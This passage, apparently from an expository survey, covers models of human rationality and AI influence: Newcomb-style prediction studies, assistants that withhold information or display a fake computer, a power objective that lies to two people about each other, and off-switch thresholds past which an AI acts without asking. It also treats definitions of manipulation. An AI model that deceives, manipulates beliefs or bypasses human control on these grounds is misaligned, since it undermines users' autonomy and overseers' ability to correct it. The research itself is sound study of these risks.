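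This reply makes the model hard to test, because an analyst who can pick a different b for every opponent can explain almost any choice after the fact. Haile and colleagues objected to quantal response with unrestricted noise for much the same reason. To predict choices, the analyst has to measure beliefs separately from them. Barak and Costa-Gomes did this for human opponents by having students spread 17 tokens, one for each other participant, over the possible numbers. For the language models, they relied on the students' written explanations. Evaluators of an AI adviser could likewise ask users how often they think the adviser recommends bad proposals, and compare their answers with the threshold of 3/7 at which a rational person stops approving.

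### Believing that an AI can predict you

A belief about an AI system can change what people do even when the system tells them nothing. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) showed this in four studies with 1,305 participants, using Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1, and box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant can take both boxes or only box B. An AI system has supposedly already predicted the choice, and box B contains the $3 only if it predicted that the participant would take only box B. Participants knew that their choice could no longer change what was in box B, but they did not know what the AI had predicted.

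Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking box B alone. Yet 41% of participants in the first study took only box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in the box. In the second study, the figures were 42 to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random device. If taking only box B is the response of interest and the random device is the baseline, the influence scores are 0.15 in the first study and between 0.27 and 0.30 in the second. The AI gave no advice, offered no reward beyond what the random device offered, and made no predictions, although the experimenters told participants that it did.

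A perfectly rational person, as defined here, would take both boxes and give the AI a score of 0. Believing that the AI predicts well doesn't change this choice, because the boxes' contents are already fixed. To explain the result, Naito and Shirado suggest that some participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. If the AI is right with probability p, a person who reasons this way expects 3p dollars from taking only box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from taking both. Taking only box B looks better when p is above two-thirds.

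On average, participants thought the AI was right about 62% of the time, which is slightly too low for this argument to work, though some must have trusted it more. But those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, so belief in its predictions can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may also have doubted that box B was already filled. For them, leaving box A behind would be an ordinary best response to a mistaken belief about the game.

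Predictions by human experts also produce the effect. In the third study, participants considered three imagined situations with the same structure, such as a job interview. They chose the equivalent of taking only box B in 11% of cases when nobody had predicted their choice, 27% when an AI had, and 37% when a human expert had.

In the last study, participants made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only box B got nothing. The share who took only box B fell over the five rounds but was still 31% in the last, twice the rate with a random device in the second study. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because participants changed their choices, while its predictions stayed the same. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation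 may be that people who keep finding box B empty have a good reason to start taking both. Either way, someone who looked only at the accuracy figures could wrongly conclude that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

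## What an AI does when its goal depends on an assumed level of rationality

An AI system that plans ahead needs its own response model to predict what a person will do after each action it might take. The level of rationality it assumes therefore affects how it behaves, as well as how an evaluator scores it. Even an assistant whose goal exactly matches the person's may hide information, limit their options or stop asking for permission, depending on the β it assumes. Figures in this section without a cited source are illustrative calculations.

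### A helpful assistant that withholds information

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study games in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same payoff. At the start, only the person knows what they want, and the assistant has to learn it. Each may see things the other can't. The assistant gains nothing by exploiting the person, so if it withholds information, it does so for the person's benefit.

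In their terms, an assistant interferes with observations if it gives the person a less informative signal when another action would have given them a more informative one and otherwise had the same effects. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the truth, for instance by deleting a line.

In one example, a person has to run a computer command with one of two settings, called flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the person the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. After reading the summary, the person expects the better flag to be worth 4.

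A perfectly rational person picks the better flag either way and gets 4 on average. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the result depends on β.

| β | Average payoff, full page | Average payoff, summary | Chance of choosing the better flag, full page | Chance of choosing the better flag, summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 3.26 | 2.92 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
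| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The payoffs at β = 1 come from Emmons and colleagues. The assistant does better with the full page when β is below about 0.77 and with the summary when β is above that.

The summary helps because a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when less is at stake. At β = 1, a person who reads that the better flag is worth only 1 picks the wrong one 27% of the time. With the summary, they always think 4 is at stake, so they are wrong less than 2% of the time. But half of those mistakes lose 7, and at lower values of β the mistakes are too frequent for the summary to help. At β = 0.5, a person with the summary picks the wrong flag 12% of the time.

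The summary has an influence score of 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.08 at β = 0.5, with the full page as the baseline and choosing the better flag as the response of interest. At β = 0.5, the person chooses correctly more often with the summary but ends up worse off than with the full page. An assistant that aimed for correct choices would therefore give the summary at both values of β, while one that aimed for the person's payoff would give it only at β = 1.

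Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that the manual page is more complicated and so easier to misinterpret. But the formula doesn't include the length of the text, so a one-line message with the exact values would do just as badly as the full page. The result depends on people taking less care when the stakes are small, which is plausible but different from information overload.

They also prove some more general results. For any β above zero, one can construct a case where the assistant should withhold information, since multiplying all the payoffs has the same effect as multiplying β. In any single decision, though, extra information can't hurt if β is close enough to zero. If β is large enough, extra information hurts whenever it changes only how much better the best option is, and never which option is best. (The proposition stating this has its inequality the wrong way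 round in print, but the proof supports this version.)

The result is different when information can change which option is best. In another example from the paper, an assistant installs software that the person needs for an experiment, and the installation succeeds half the time. Running the experiment is worth +1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. The assistant can switch on logging so the person sees any error message. At β = 1, the person averages 0.25 with the log and −0.19 without it, and the log helps at every β above zero.

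### Optimal and naive people

An assistant may also have reason to hide things from a perfectly rational person, though not the same one. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which of them will work on the person's machine. If the assistant can communicate only by removing versions from the list, its best option is to remove the incompatible ones. The person then picks any version that remains.

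Each removal on its own hides a fact about what is available. But a person who knows the assistant's rule can tell from the shortened list which versions work, which is more useful. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person plays optimally, the assistant never needs a policy that is less informative as a whole. The assistant also doesn't need to remove anything if it can tell the person what it knows. In the example with the two flags, by contrast, the assistant could tell the person everything it knows, and its summary is less informative even to someone who knows its rule.

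People who choose naively give the assistant another reason to interfere. Suppose a person has to pick one of two computers for a job, and both are built around ordinary processors. The person cares slightly about which company made the processor, and a great deal about whether a computer has graphics chips. The assistant will later have to choose between computers with and without graphics chips on the person's behalf, and it doesn't know which they prefer. To find out, it can make one of the two computers look as if it had graphics chips and see which the person picks.

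In Emmons and colleagues' version, the first choice is worth up to 1 and the later one up to 10. If each preference is equally likely, an honest display gives an average of 1 + 5 = 6, because the assistant has to guess the person's preference later. The false display gives 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. The person could achieve the same result without deception by using the first choice as a code, picking the left computer to mean "graphics chips" and the right one to mean "ordinary". But Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because the person and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand. If the person can tell the assistant their preference, the average is 11.

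This assistant fully shares the person's goals, yet it shows them a computer that doesn't exist. It does this because it assumes the person believes whatever is displayed and never volunteers a preference. A developer can remove the incentive by giving the person a way to say what they want.

### Hiding products from a noisy shopper

To see how the incentive changes with β, Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products that it expects to be worst, and the person makes a Boltzmann choice among the rest based on the attribute they can see. Hiding a product gives the person some of the assistant's information, but it also stops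 them from using what they know about that product.

They ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β between 0.01 and 100. When the assistant knew the second attribute of two products and β was 0.01, it did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to making the choice itself. This was true even though the person had more information than the assistant did. At higher values of β, hiding too many products became costly. The two extremes are easy to calculate exactly:

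| Products hidden | Average value, person who chooses at random | Average value, perfectly rational person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With the same information, the assistant hides one product from a rational person, which gains only 0.02, and four from a person who chooses at random, which gains 0.21.

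In the simulation, the assistant's incentive to hide products also grew as it learned more. An assistant with no private information did worse with each product it hid. An assistant that sees the second attribute of all five products should hide two or three of them from a perfectly rational person.

Emmons and colleagues didn't test this on people, and they list other models of human choice as future work. The simulation shows what an assistant would do if it assumed a given β, whether or not that β describes real people.

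### A measure of human power with human error built in

An assistant that tries to help people get what they want has to know what that is. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system that doesn't try to find out. Its aim is to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals that they might have. To calculate this, the system considers each possible goal in turn and estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they pursued it. The person's power, in bits, is

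W = log₂ Σ V^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and expresses a preference for reliable outcomes. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2 and one bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has a sum of 4 × ¼ = 1 and no power.

The probabilities V come from a response model in which a person acts out of habit with some probability and otherwise makes a Boltzmann choice. The person has fixed beliefs about how other people will behave, which may be wrong, and expects the worst from the AI system except where it has committed itself in advance.

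Heitzig and Potham say they make this last assumption to give the system an incentive, not because it is realistic. A system that believes people expect the worst can increase people's power by making binding promises, for instance by labelling its buttons and then doing what the labels describe. Developers could also choose other parts of a response model to create incentives. But a response model chosen for its effect on the system's behaviour may give a poor measure of the system's influence.

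β can also vary with the situation, which gives the system a reason to put people in situations where they think more clearly. This seems a desirable incentive, at least if the system has some way of telling when people are thinking clearly.

### How many options to offer

Suppose the system decides how many options to give a person, and each option achieves a different goal. Achieving their goal is worth 1 to the person, and anything else is worth 0. With k options, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the one they want with probability

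p = exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1).

Each of the k goals contributes p^ζ to the sum, so the person's power is log₂(k × p^ζ). Adding an option increases k but lowers p. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (exp(β) + k − 1), and therefore

k = (exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1).

The table rounds this to the best whole number for ζ = 2.

| β | Best number of options | Chance that the person picks the one they want | Power in bits |
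| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 147 | 0.50 | 5.22 |

At β = 5, the system offers a person 147 options and the person picks the wrong one half the time, although Heitzig and Potham say that their system avoids overwhelming people with options. With 10 options the person would be right 94% of the time, but that menu scores only 3.15 bits on the measure. When β is large, the chance of picking the right option from the highest-scoring menu is close to 1 − 1/ζ, so setting ζ = 2 means accepting mistakes about half the time. A designer who wanted people to succeed nine times in ten would need a ζ of about 10.

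Raising β by 1 makes the best menu almost three times as long. If the system assumes β = 5 and the person's β is really 2, the person faces 147 options and finds the right one 5% of the time. Their power is then −1.55 bits, compared with 1.09 for the best menu. If the system assumes β = 2 and the person's β is really 5, the person gets only 6 options and has 2.49 bits of power, compared with 5.22 for the best menu.

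When the assumed rationality is low enough, the system stops offering a choice. Suppose it can do task A, do task B, or label two buttons and let the person press one. If it does task A, the sum is 1, because one goal is certain to come about. If it labels the buttons, the sum is 2p². This exceeds 1 only if p is above 0.71, which requires a β above about 0.88. A system that assumes a lower β will do one of the tasks without asking, even though it has no information about which one the person wants.

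These numbers depend on how the Boltzmann formula treats long lists. Every added option makes a mistake more likely by the same amount, however different it is from the one the person wants. People's choices don't always follow the formula in this respect, as the earlier discussion of duplicate options showed. A real menu of 147 items might be easy to use if it were well organised.

### Asking for confirmation

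The same system sometimes asks people to confirm their commands. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants either A or B and has a fixed chance of giving the wrong answer each time they are asked. The system acts only after the person has given the same answer k times in a row, and starts again if they contradict themselves. A larger k makes the system less likely to do the wrong thing but makes the person wait longer. With a 10% error rate and a 1% loss in value for each step of waiting, Heitzig and Potham find that the best k is 3, so the system asks for confirmation twice.

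*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) reworks the theory, deriving the formula for power from a list of axioms and treating the model of human behaviour as a separate input. That model describes how people have adapted to the system's past actions and doesn't assume that they know its policy. The formula for the best menu is unchanged, but with the same error rate and the same penalty for waiting, the system now asks back only once.

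The difference arises because the person's result loses value in the earlier version only if they contradict themselves and have to start again, while in the later version it loses value with every step. In the later version, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the system never asks back, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice.

The number of confirmations can also fall as people become less reliable. In the later version, the system doesn't ask for confirmation if the error rate is 1%, asks once if it is 10%, and asks twice if it is 30%. At 50%, it doesn't ask, because the answers carry no information. So a system that doesn't ask for confirmation may be assuming either that people rarely make mistakes or that they are too unreliable for their answers to help.

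### Shaping what people expect of each other

Some of the incentives are less welcome. In an example from the 2025 paper, two perfectly rational people each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Their chances of achieving their goals are below, with the first person's chance first.

| | Second person cooperates | Second person defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First person cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/3, 1 |
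| First person defects | 1, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

Each person does better by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. If both have correct beliefs and neither randomises, one cooperates and succeeds with probability 1/3, while the other defects and is certain to succeed. If the AI system can control what each believes about the other, it does best by convincing both that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and each succeeds with probability 3/4.

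This result scores higher on the system's measure because the measure gives extra weight to whoever has the least power. Total success also rises, from 1.33 to 1.5. But one person's chance of success falls from 1 to 3/4 because they believed something false. If that person would otherwise have defected, the system's influence score for getting them to cooperate is 1, the highest possible.

Such a lie works only if people's beliefs stay wrong. If the two play again and see that the other cooperated, each has a reason to defect next time. The model leaves this out because it treats beliefs about other people as fixed, much as a fixed response table leaves out learning about the adviser. It could therefore exaggerate what the lie achieves over time.

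In both papers, Heitzig and Potham list manipulating people's beliefs among the possible effects of their objective. They say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, because the system would do it only when it increases total human power. As a remedy, they suggest penalising the system for any gap between what people believe about each other and how they actually behave.

Their warning about the response model may matter more in practice. In both papers, they say that training could produce a world model that is "convenient" but inaccurate, particularly in the parts that describe human behaviour. For example, in the long-menu case, a system that assumes β = 5 calculates that it gives the person 5.22 bits of power. If the person's β is 2, they have −1.55 bits, and the system could have done better by offering six options. The system's own calculations would not reveal this error, and training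 that rewarded high estimates of human power would favour the mistaken value of β.

### Empowerment needs no forecast of the person

Using a measure that doesn't predict what people will do can avoid the problem. One such measure is empowerment, in the technical sense of the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens afterwards. Calculating it requires finding the way of acting that would carry the most information. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that this way of acting is used only to score a situation. It doesn't forecast how the person will behave or refer to any goal.

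Empowerment therefore can't go wrong because of a mistaken β, but it also can't account for human error. A menu with k distinct outcomes gives log₂ k bits of empowerment, so a system that maximised empowerment would always add another option. As Heitzig and Potham point out, it would also have no reason to ask for confirmation.

Because empowerment leaves out goals, maximising it can also favour choices that don't matter to the person. Suppose one control panel lets a person choose among 1,024 background patterns they don't care about, and another lets them achieve any of the four things they might want. The first gives 10 bits of empowerment and the second gives 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer the first kind of panel.

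They also examine how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This measure can reach its maximum even if every button does the wrong thing. If someone swaps the labels on two buttons, an observer who knows about the swap can tell exactly what the person wanted, though the person never gets it. The information score for Dahl's contrary son had the same weakness, because it also didn't account for direction.

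The goal-based measure avoids both problems, but it depends on the system's model of the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results hold for the modelled human and apply to a real person only as far as the model is accurate. So a developer has to choose between a measure that leaves out human error and one that relies on an estimate of it.

### Whether to let a person switch it off

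An AI system's model of a person also affects whether it will accept their control. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a system can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It assumes the person has a 1% chance of pressing each whenever they can. In most cases, it enables only the pause button, because destroying the system would end its help permanently. It enables both if the chance of destruction is 0.1% and the person would keep at least 92% of their effective options without its help. It disables both in the few cases where the person can do almost nothing without the system.

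In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI system can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether it should go ahead. The system isn't sure whether the person would want the action, but the person knows.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. If the system acts immediately, the average payoff is 0.4. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. If it waits for the person to decide, a perfectly rational person allows the action only when it is good, so the average payoff is 0.7. A system whose goal is to maximize the person's payoff therefore does best by waiting.

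A Boltzmann-rational person makes the right decision with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). The average payoff from waiting is then

0.7 × p − 0.3 × (1 − p) = p − 0.3.

Waiting gives more than the 0.4 from acting only if p is above 0.7, so the system should wait only if the person is right more often than the action is good. The probability p reaches 0.7 when β is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. At β = 1, waiting gives 0.43, slightly better than acting. At β = 0.5, it gives 0.32, so the system does better to act without asking.

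The more confident the system is, the more rational the person has to be for the system to wait for them. If the system believes the action is good with probability 0.9, β must be above 2.2, and at 0.99 it must be above 4.6. A system that gets better at predicting what people want, while their rationality stays the same, will eventually stop waiting for them. Whether this is a problem depends on whether its confidence is justified.

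The type of error the system assumes also matters. If the payoffs are +10 and −10, the threshold for β falls to 0.085, because a Boltzmann-rational person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone with a β of 0.62 is right 65% of the time with payoffs of 1 and almost always right with payoffs of 10, so the system would overrule them on small matters and defer to them on large ones. If it assumed instead that people make the wrong decision 35% of the time whatever is at stake, it would overrule them on both. Both models predict the same error rate for small decisions, so the system couldn't learn from records of everyday use which model was right.

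### Help or paternalism

An assistant that adapts to human error can look considerate or controlling. One argument for the considerate view is that any interface has to offer some number of options and some amount of detail. A designer who ignores human error is in effect assuming that people are perfectly rational. Emmons and colleagues stress that all the interference in their models is for the person's benefit, and conclude that not all of it is inherently bad. Many people would rather read a summary than a manual, and a confirmation request leaves the final decision with the person.

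The case for calling it paternalism is that an assistant can't observe a mistake directly. It sees only a choice that differs from the one its model ranks best, and the model may have left out something the person cares about. As explained earlier, reading the noise as mistakes and reading it as hidden tastes predict exactly the same choices, but they imply opposite conclusions about what the assistant should do.

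In the example with the two flags, suppose β is 1 and the noise consists of the person's own tastes. The full page is then worth 4.16 to them and the summary 4.02, leaving out a constant that is the same for both. Under this reading, extra information never hurts at any β. In the off-switch game, if the person's apparent errors reflect tastes that the system can't see, the system should let them decide at every finite β, because they know something it doesn't. The threshold of 0.85 exists only if the apparent errors are actual mistakes.

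A system that overrules people may also never find out that it has underestimated their rationality. If it assumes that β is 0.5, it acts without asking, so it gets no further evidence about how well the person would have decided. A system that assumes too high a β keeps asking, so it sees the person's mistakes.

In Heitzig and Potham's example of very strong protection, the system can offer a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option and so increases the person's power, but taking it would destroy almost all of that power. With Heitzig and Potham's parameters, the system provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at any given step is below about one in a million. Many people would approve of this, but the calculation ignores why someone might want the pill, so it treats a carefully considered decision to take it the same as an accident.

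To address such worries, Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could say when they are withholding information and let users override them. Openness would preserve the benefit of the summary, since the person in that example already knows the assistant's policy and has correct beliefs about what the summary leaves out. But it would make the false display of the two computers ineffective and stop the system from convincing two people that each was about to defect.

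Letting the user choose would lower their average payoff, because a person who makes mistakes with the flags may also make mistakes about which document to read. At β = 1, they would pick the summary over the full page only 52% of the time, and their average payoff would be 3.90, compared with 3.93 if the assistant decided for them.

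## Rational persuasion, manipulation and the baseline between them

A large influence score doesn't by itself mean that an AI system has manipulated anyone. A navigation app that sends drivers down a faster road changes what they do, and few of them would object. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that an algorithm that never changed anyone's behaviour would be ineffective. Whether a system manipulated people depends on whether it informed them, worked on their emotions or changed what they want. A response model offers a way to distinguish informing people from the other two, because it predicts how far information alone would move someone. Figures in this section without a cited source are illustrative calculations.

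### The argument from reasons

The usual argument for treating the perfectly rational person as the dividing line runs as follows:

1. Legitimate influence works by giving people reasons.
2. A perfectly rational person responds only to reasons.
3. So if an AI system moves real people further than it would move a rational person, something other than reasons accounts for the difference, and that part of its influence is manipulative.

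Zardiashvili (2024) defends something close to the first premise in *Power and dignity*. On this account, persuasion gives people reasons they can evaluate through conscious deliberation. If a teacher wants students to attend in person during a pandemic, explaining the benefits and bringing a chocolate cake are both persuasion. Changing university policy so that online students count as absent is coercion, because it leaves them no acceptable alternative. Falsely announcing such a policy is manipulation, because it changes how students see their options while hiding something they need to know.

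The argument leads to a measure, which can be called the excess:

excess = observed shift − rational shift.

The observed shift is the influence score. The rational shift is the score the AI would get from a perfectly rational person who has the same wants and starting beliefs, receives the same messages, and knows the AI's policy. If this person didn't know the policy, lying could produce no excess over the rational shift, because a rational person who wrongly thought the AI was honest would follow its advice too. The excess therefore includes influence that exploits people's ignorance of the AI as well as their poor reasoning.

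The second premise causes a problem when the reason is a threat. In Dahl's example, the professor threatens to fail Jones. A rational student would respond in much the same way as Jones, so there is little or no excess, though many people would object to the threat. Zardiashvili also separates reasons from rationality. Someone held at gunpoint usually acts out of fear, not calculation, yet knows what is happening. For Zardiashvili, manipulation subverts conscious deliberation, not rationality. On this view, a person who deliberates consciously but gets the probabilities wrong would have a positive excess without having been manipulated.

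### The excess in the approval case

The table shows the measure applied to the approval case. In the third row, the rational person scores 0.60 if, as before, ties go to approval.

| Adviser recommends | What the person does | Influence score | Rational person's score | Excess | Person's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good proposals only | Follows the advice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
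| Good proposals only | Rejects everything | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Good proposals and 3/7 of bad ones | Follows the advice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Good proposals and half of bad ones | Follows the advice | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| All proposals | Follows the advice | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

In the last row, the adviser recommends everything and the person believes it, so all of the adviser's influence is excess, as common sense would suggest. The third row shows the best committed policy against a rational person. This policy has no excess influence, just like honest advice, yet it gets the person to approve a bad proposal in 30% of all cases.

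The measure also doesn't depend on how the person reached their decision. Someone in the third row may know the policy and have decided that approving is no worse than rejecting. Or they may believe that the adviser never recommends a bad proposal, when in fact half of the proposals they approve are bad. The excess is zero in both cases, because a rational person would have made the same choices. If the adviser then recommends half of the bad proposals instead of 3/7, the person with the false belief is only slightly more mistaken and their payoff falls by only 0.05, but the excess rises from 0 to 0.65.

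An adviser can even produce an excess by telling the truth. Suppose it correctly says that one proposal has a 0.4 chance of being good, compared with the usual 0.3. A rational person still rejects the proposal, but a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 5 becomes more likely to approve it by mistake, with a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.12. The excess is 0.15, though the adviser has done nothing wrong. So the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Something other than reasons does account for the excess, but it may be the person's carelessness in handling a good reason.

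### Intent, covertness and harm

One reply is to accept that the committed policy isn't manipulative, because the person knows the odds, knows how often the adviser recommends bad proposals, and does as well on average as they would alone. An honest adviser would have helped them more, but failing to help isn't manipulation. This position is reasonable when the person knows the policy. With most AI systems they don't, and a zero excess then reflects the formula's assumption that they do.

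*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Incentives can't distinguish the rows of the table, because an adviser rewarded for approvals has the same incentive in every row. Carroll and colleagues consider an incentive neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

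They count a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Under one test they describe, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a system has intent if it had alternatives and its action was at least as good as any of them, judged by its own goal and its own model of the world. That model includes a response model, which predicts how the user will respond to advice. An adviser that assumes its user is rational can do no better than the committed policy, so it passes the test when it follows that policy. An adviser that expects its user to follow all advice would do better by recommending everything, so it fails the test with the same policy. An evaluator would therefore have to know the adviser's response model to apply the test.

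Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Under the committed policy, the person doesn't know which recommendations are for bad proposals, which is what they most need to know. Yet the policy doesn't look manipulative by the standard of covertness, because the person knows the policy itself in full. Zardiashvili treats manipulation as hidden influence but acknowledges the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that it is unclear what has to stay hidden.

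Some manipulation isn't hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of guilt trips, though they think covertness is a good proxy for manipulation in most cases. Measuring the excess over the rational baseline doesn't identify guilt trips any better unless the analyst decides how to treat guilt. Giving in counts as excess if guilt clouds the person's judgment, but a rational person would also give in if guilt is itself something they want to avoid. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes manipulation as sometimes hidden but always careless. Carroll and colleagues cite a related view from the philosopher Marcia Baron, that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. An AI system trained only to win approvals, by whatever means, would fit that description well.

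Measuring harm requires its own baseline. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Compared with having no adviser, the committed policy does no harm on average, since the person loses 1 on 30% of proposals and gains 1 on another 30%. Compared with honest advice, it leaves the person worse off by an average of 0.30 per proposal. Carroll and colleagues warn against using people's initial state as the baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. They point to attempts to estimate the "natural shifts" that would have happened without the system. A definition of manipulation that required harm would also exclude the assistant that showed its user a nonexistent computer, since the user ended up better off.

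### Learning sensibly from a misleading sample

The believing person in the approval case makes a crude mistake. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a platform can also mislead someone who reasons carefully about everything except the platform.

In their model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product has a quality of 1 (good) or 0 (bad), which the user can't see directly. A user who keeps buying a bad product eventually gets bad news about it, at rate γ. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that features such as attractive graphics or easy early wins in a game mask the bad news until the gloss wears off, at rate ρ. The user knows that glossy products exist and how common they are.

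The user learns by Bayes' rule. Let μ be their belief that a product is good and λ the probability they give to its still being glossy if it is bad. While they keep buying and hear no bad news, μ rises at the rate

μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ.

The factor 1 − λ accounts for the gloss the user expects. If they think a bad product would probably still get a glossy description, they learn little from the absence of bad news.

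Before AI, the platform knows no more than the user, but with AI it can use data on similar customers to work out which products are initially glossy. The user doesn't realise this, so they draw no conclusions from which products the platform offers them. Acemoglu and colleagues say this could be called a behavioural bias, but they prefer to see it as ordinary ignorance of what platforms can do.

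Suppose half of all products are good and half of the bad ones start out glossy. Gloss lasts ten months on average, and bad news then takes another month on average. After three months without bad news, the user puts the probability that the product is good at 0.70. That estimate is correct if the platform chose the product without knowing about its gloss. If the platform chose it because it was glossy, the true probability is 0, since only bad products are glossy in the model. In both cases the user has handled the evidence correctly, and nobody has told them anything false.

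Whether the platform gains from this depends on how long the gloss lasts. In the example, 82% of people who bought a glossy product would still have had no bad news after three months. If gloss lasted only half a month on average, the figure would be 10%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss fades quickly, AI makes both the platform and its users better off, because the platform does best by guiding users to good products. When gloss lasts, the platform's profits rise and users are worse off. A larger range of products then harms users more, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

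A fully rational user would ask why the platform was offering a particular product. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this allows an equilibrium in which the user treats any offer other than the product they currently rate highest as a sign of manipulation, so the platform can't use its extra knowledge at all. Measured against this user, everything the platform achieves with its knowledge of gloss is excess. The rational benchmark can therefore label influence as manipulation even when it steers people to better products.

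Real populations probably contain both kinds of user. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a mix of fully rational users and naive ones who overestimate how informative digital ads are. The naive users do worse when the platform earns its money from advertising than when it charges a subscription.

### Separating too much trust from poor judgment

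Researchers often define appropriate reliance on AI advice as accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition doesn't distinguish between different mistakes. Even a perfectly rational person accepts some wrong advice, because they can't always tell that it is wrong.

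Their alternative uses cases where a person's own initial judgment differs from the AI's recommendation. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person goes with the AI. Guo and colleagues then calculate four average payoffs:

- the baseline, from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, is better overall;
- the benchmark, from a rational decision-maker who sees each case and follows whichever is more likely to be right;
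- the payoff of a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real person does, but can choose in which cases;
- the real person's payoff.

The gap between the second and third payoffs is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the third and fourth is the "discrimination loss", which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline puts both on a common scale.

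For example, take 100 yes-or-no cases in which the person and the AI disagree. The AI is right in 90% of the 60 routine cases and 20% of the 40 unusual ones. Always following the AI gives 62 correct answers. The rational decision-maker follows it only in the routine cases and gets 86. A real person follows it in 80% of both kinds of case and gets about 57. A rational decision-maker who also had to follow it in 80 cases would get 74. The person therefore loses 12 correct answers by relying on the AI too much and about 17 by failing to tell the cases apart, or 0.5 and 0.7 on the common scale. Showing this person the AI's overall accuracy might reduce the first loss, but wouldn't help them recognise unusual cases.

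If the person instead followed the AI in 60% of cases of each kind, they would rely on it as often as the rational decision-maker does. The excess compares only overall rates, so it would show nothing wrong, even though the person would get only 52 answers right, fewer than before. Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments and found sources of loss that were absent from the original interpretations.

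The method measures errors in how people use advice but does not identify who caused them. The rational decision-maker in the benchmark knows how reliable the AI is in each kind of case. Real people may do worse than this benchmark because the AI exploited them or because an honest AI was hard to judge. In the approval case, someone who follows the committed adviser has no loss of either kind, even though half of the proposals they approve are bad.

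### An experiment with manipulative assistants

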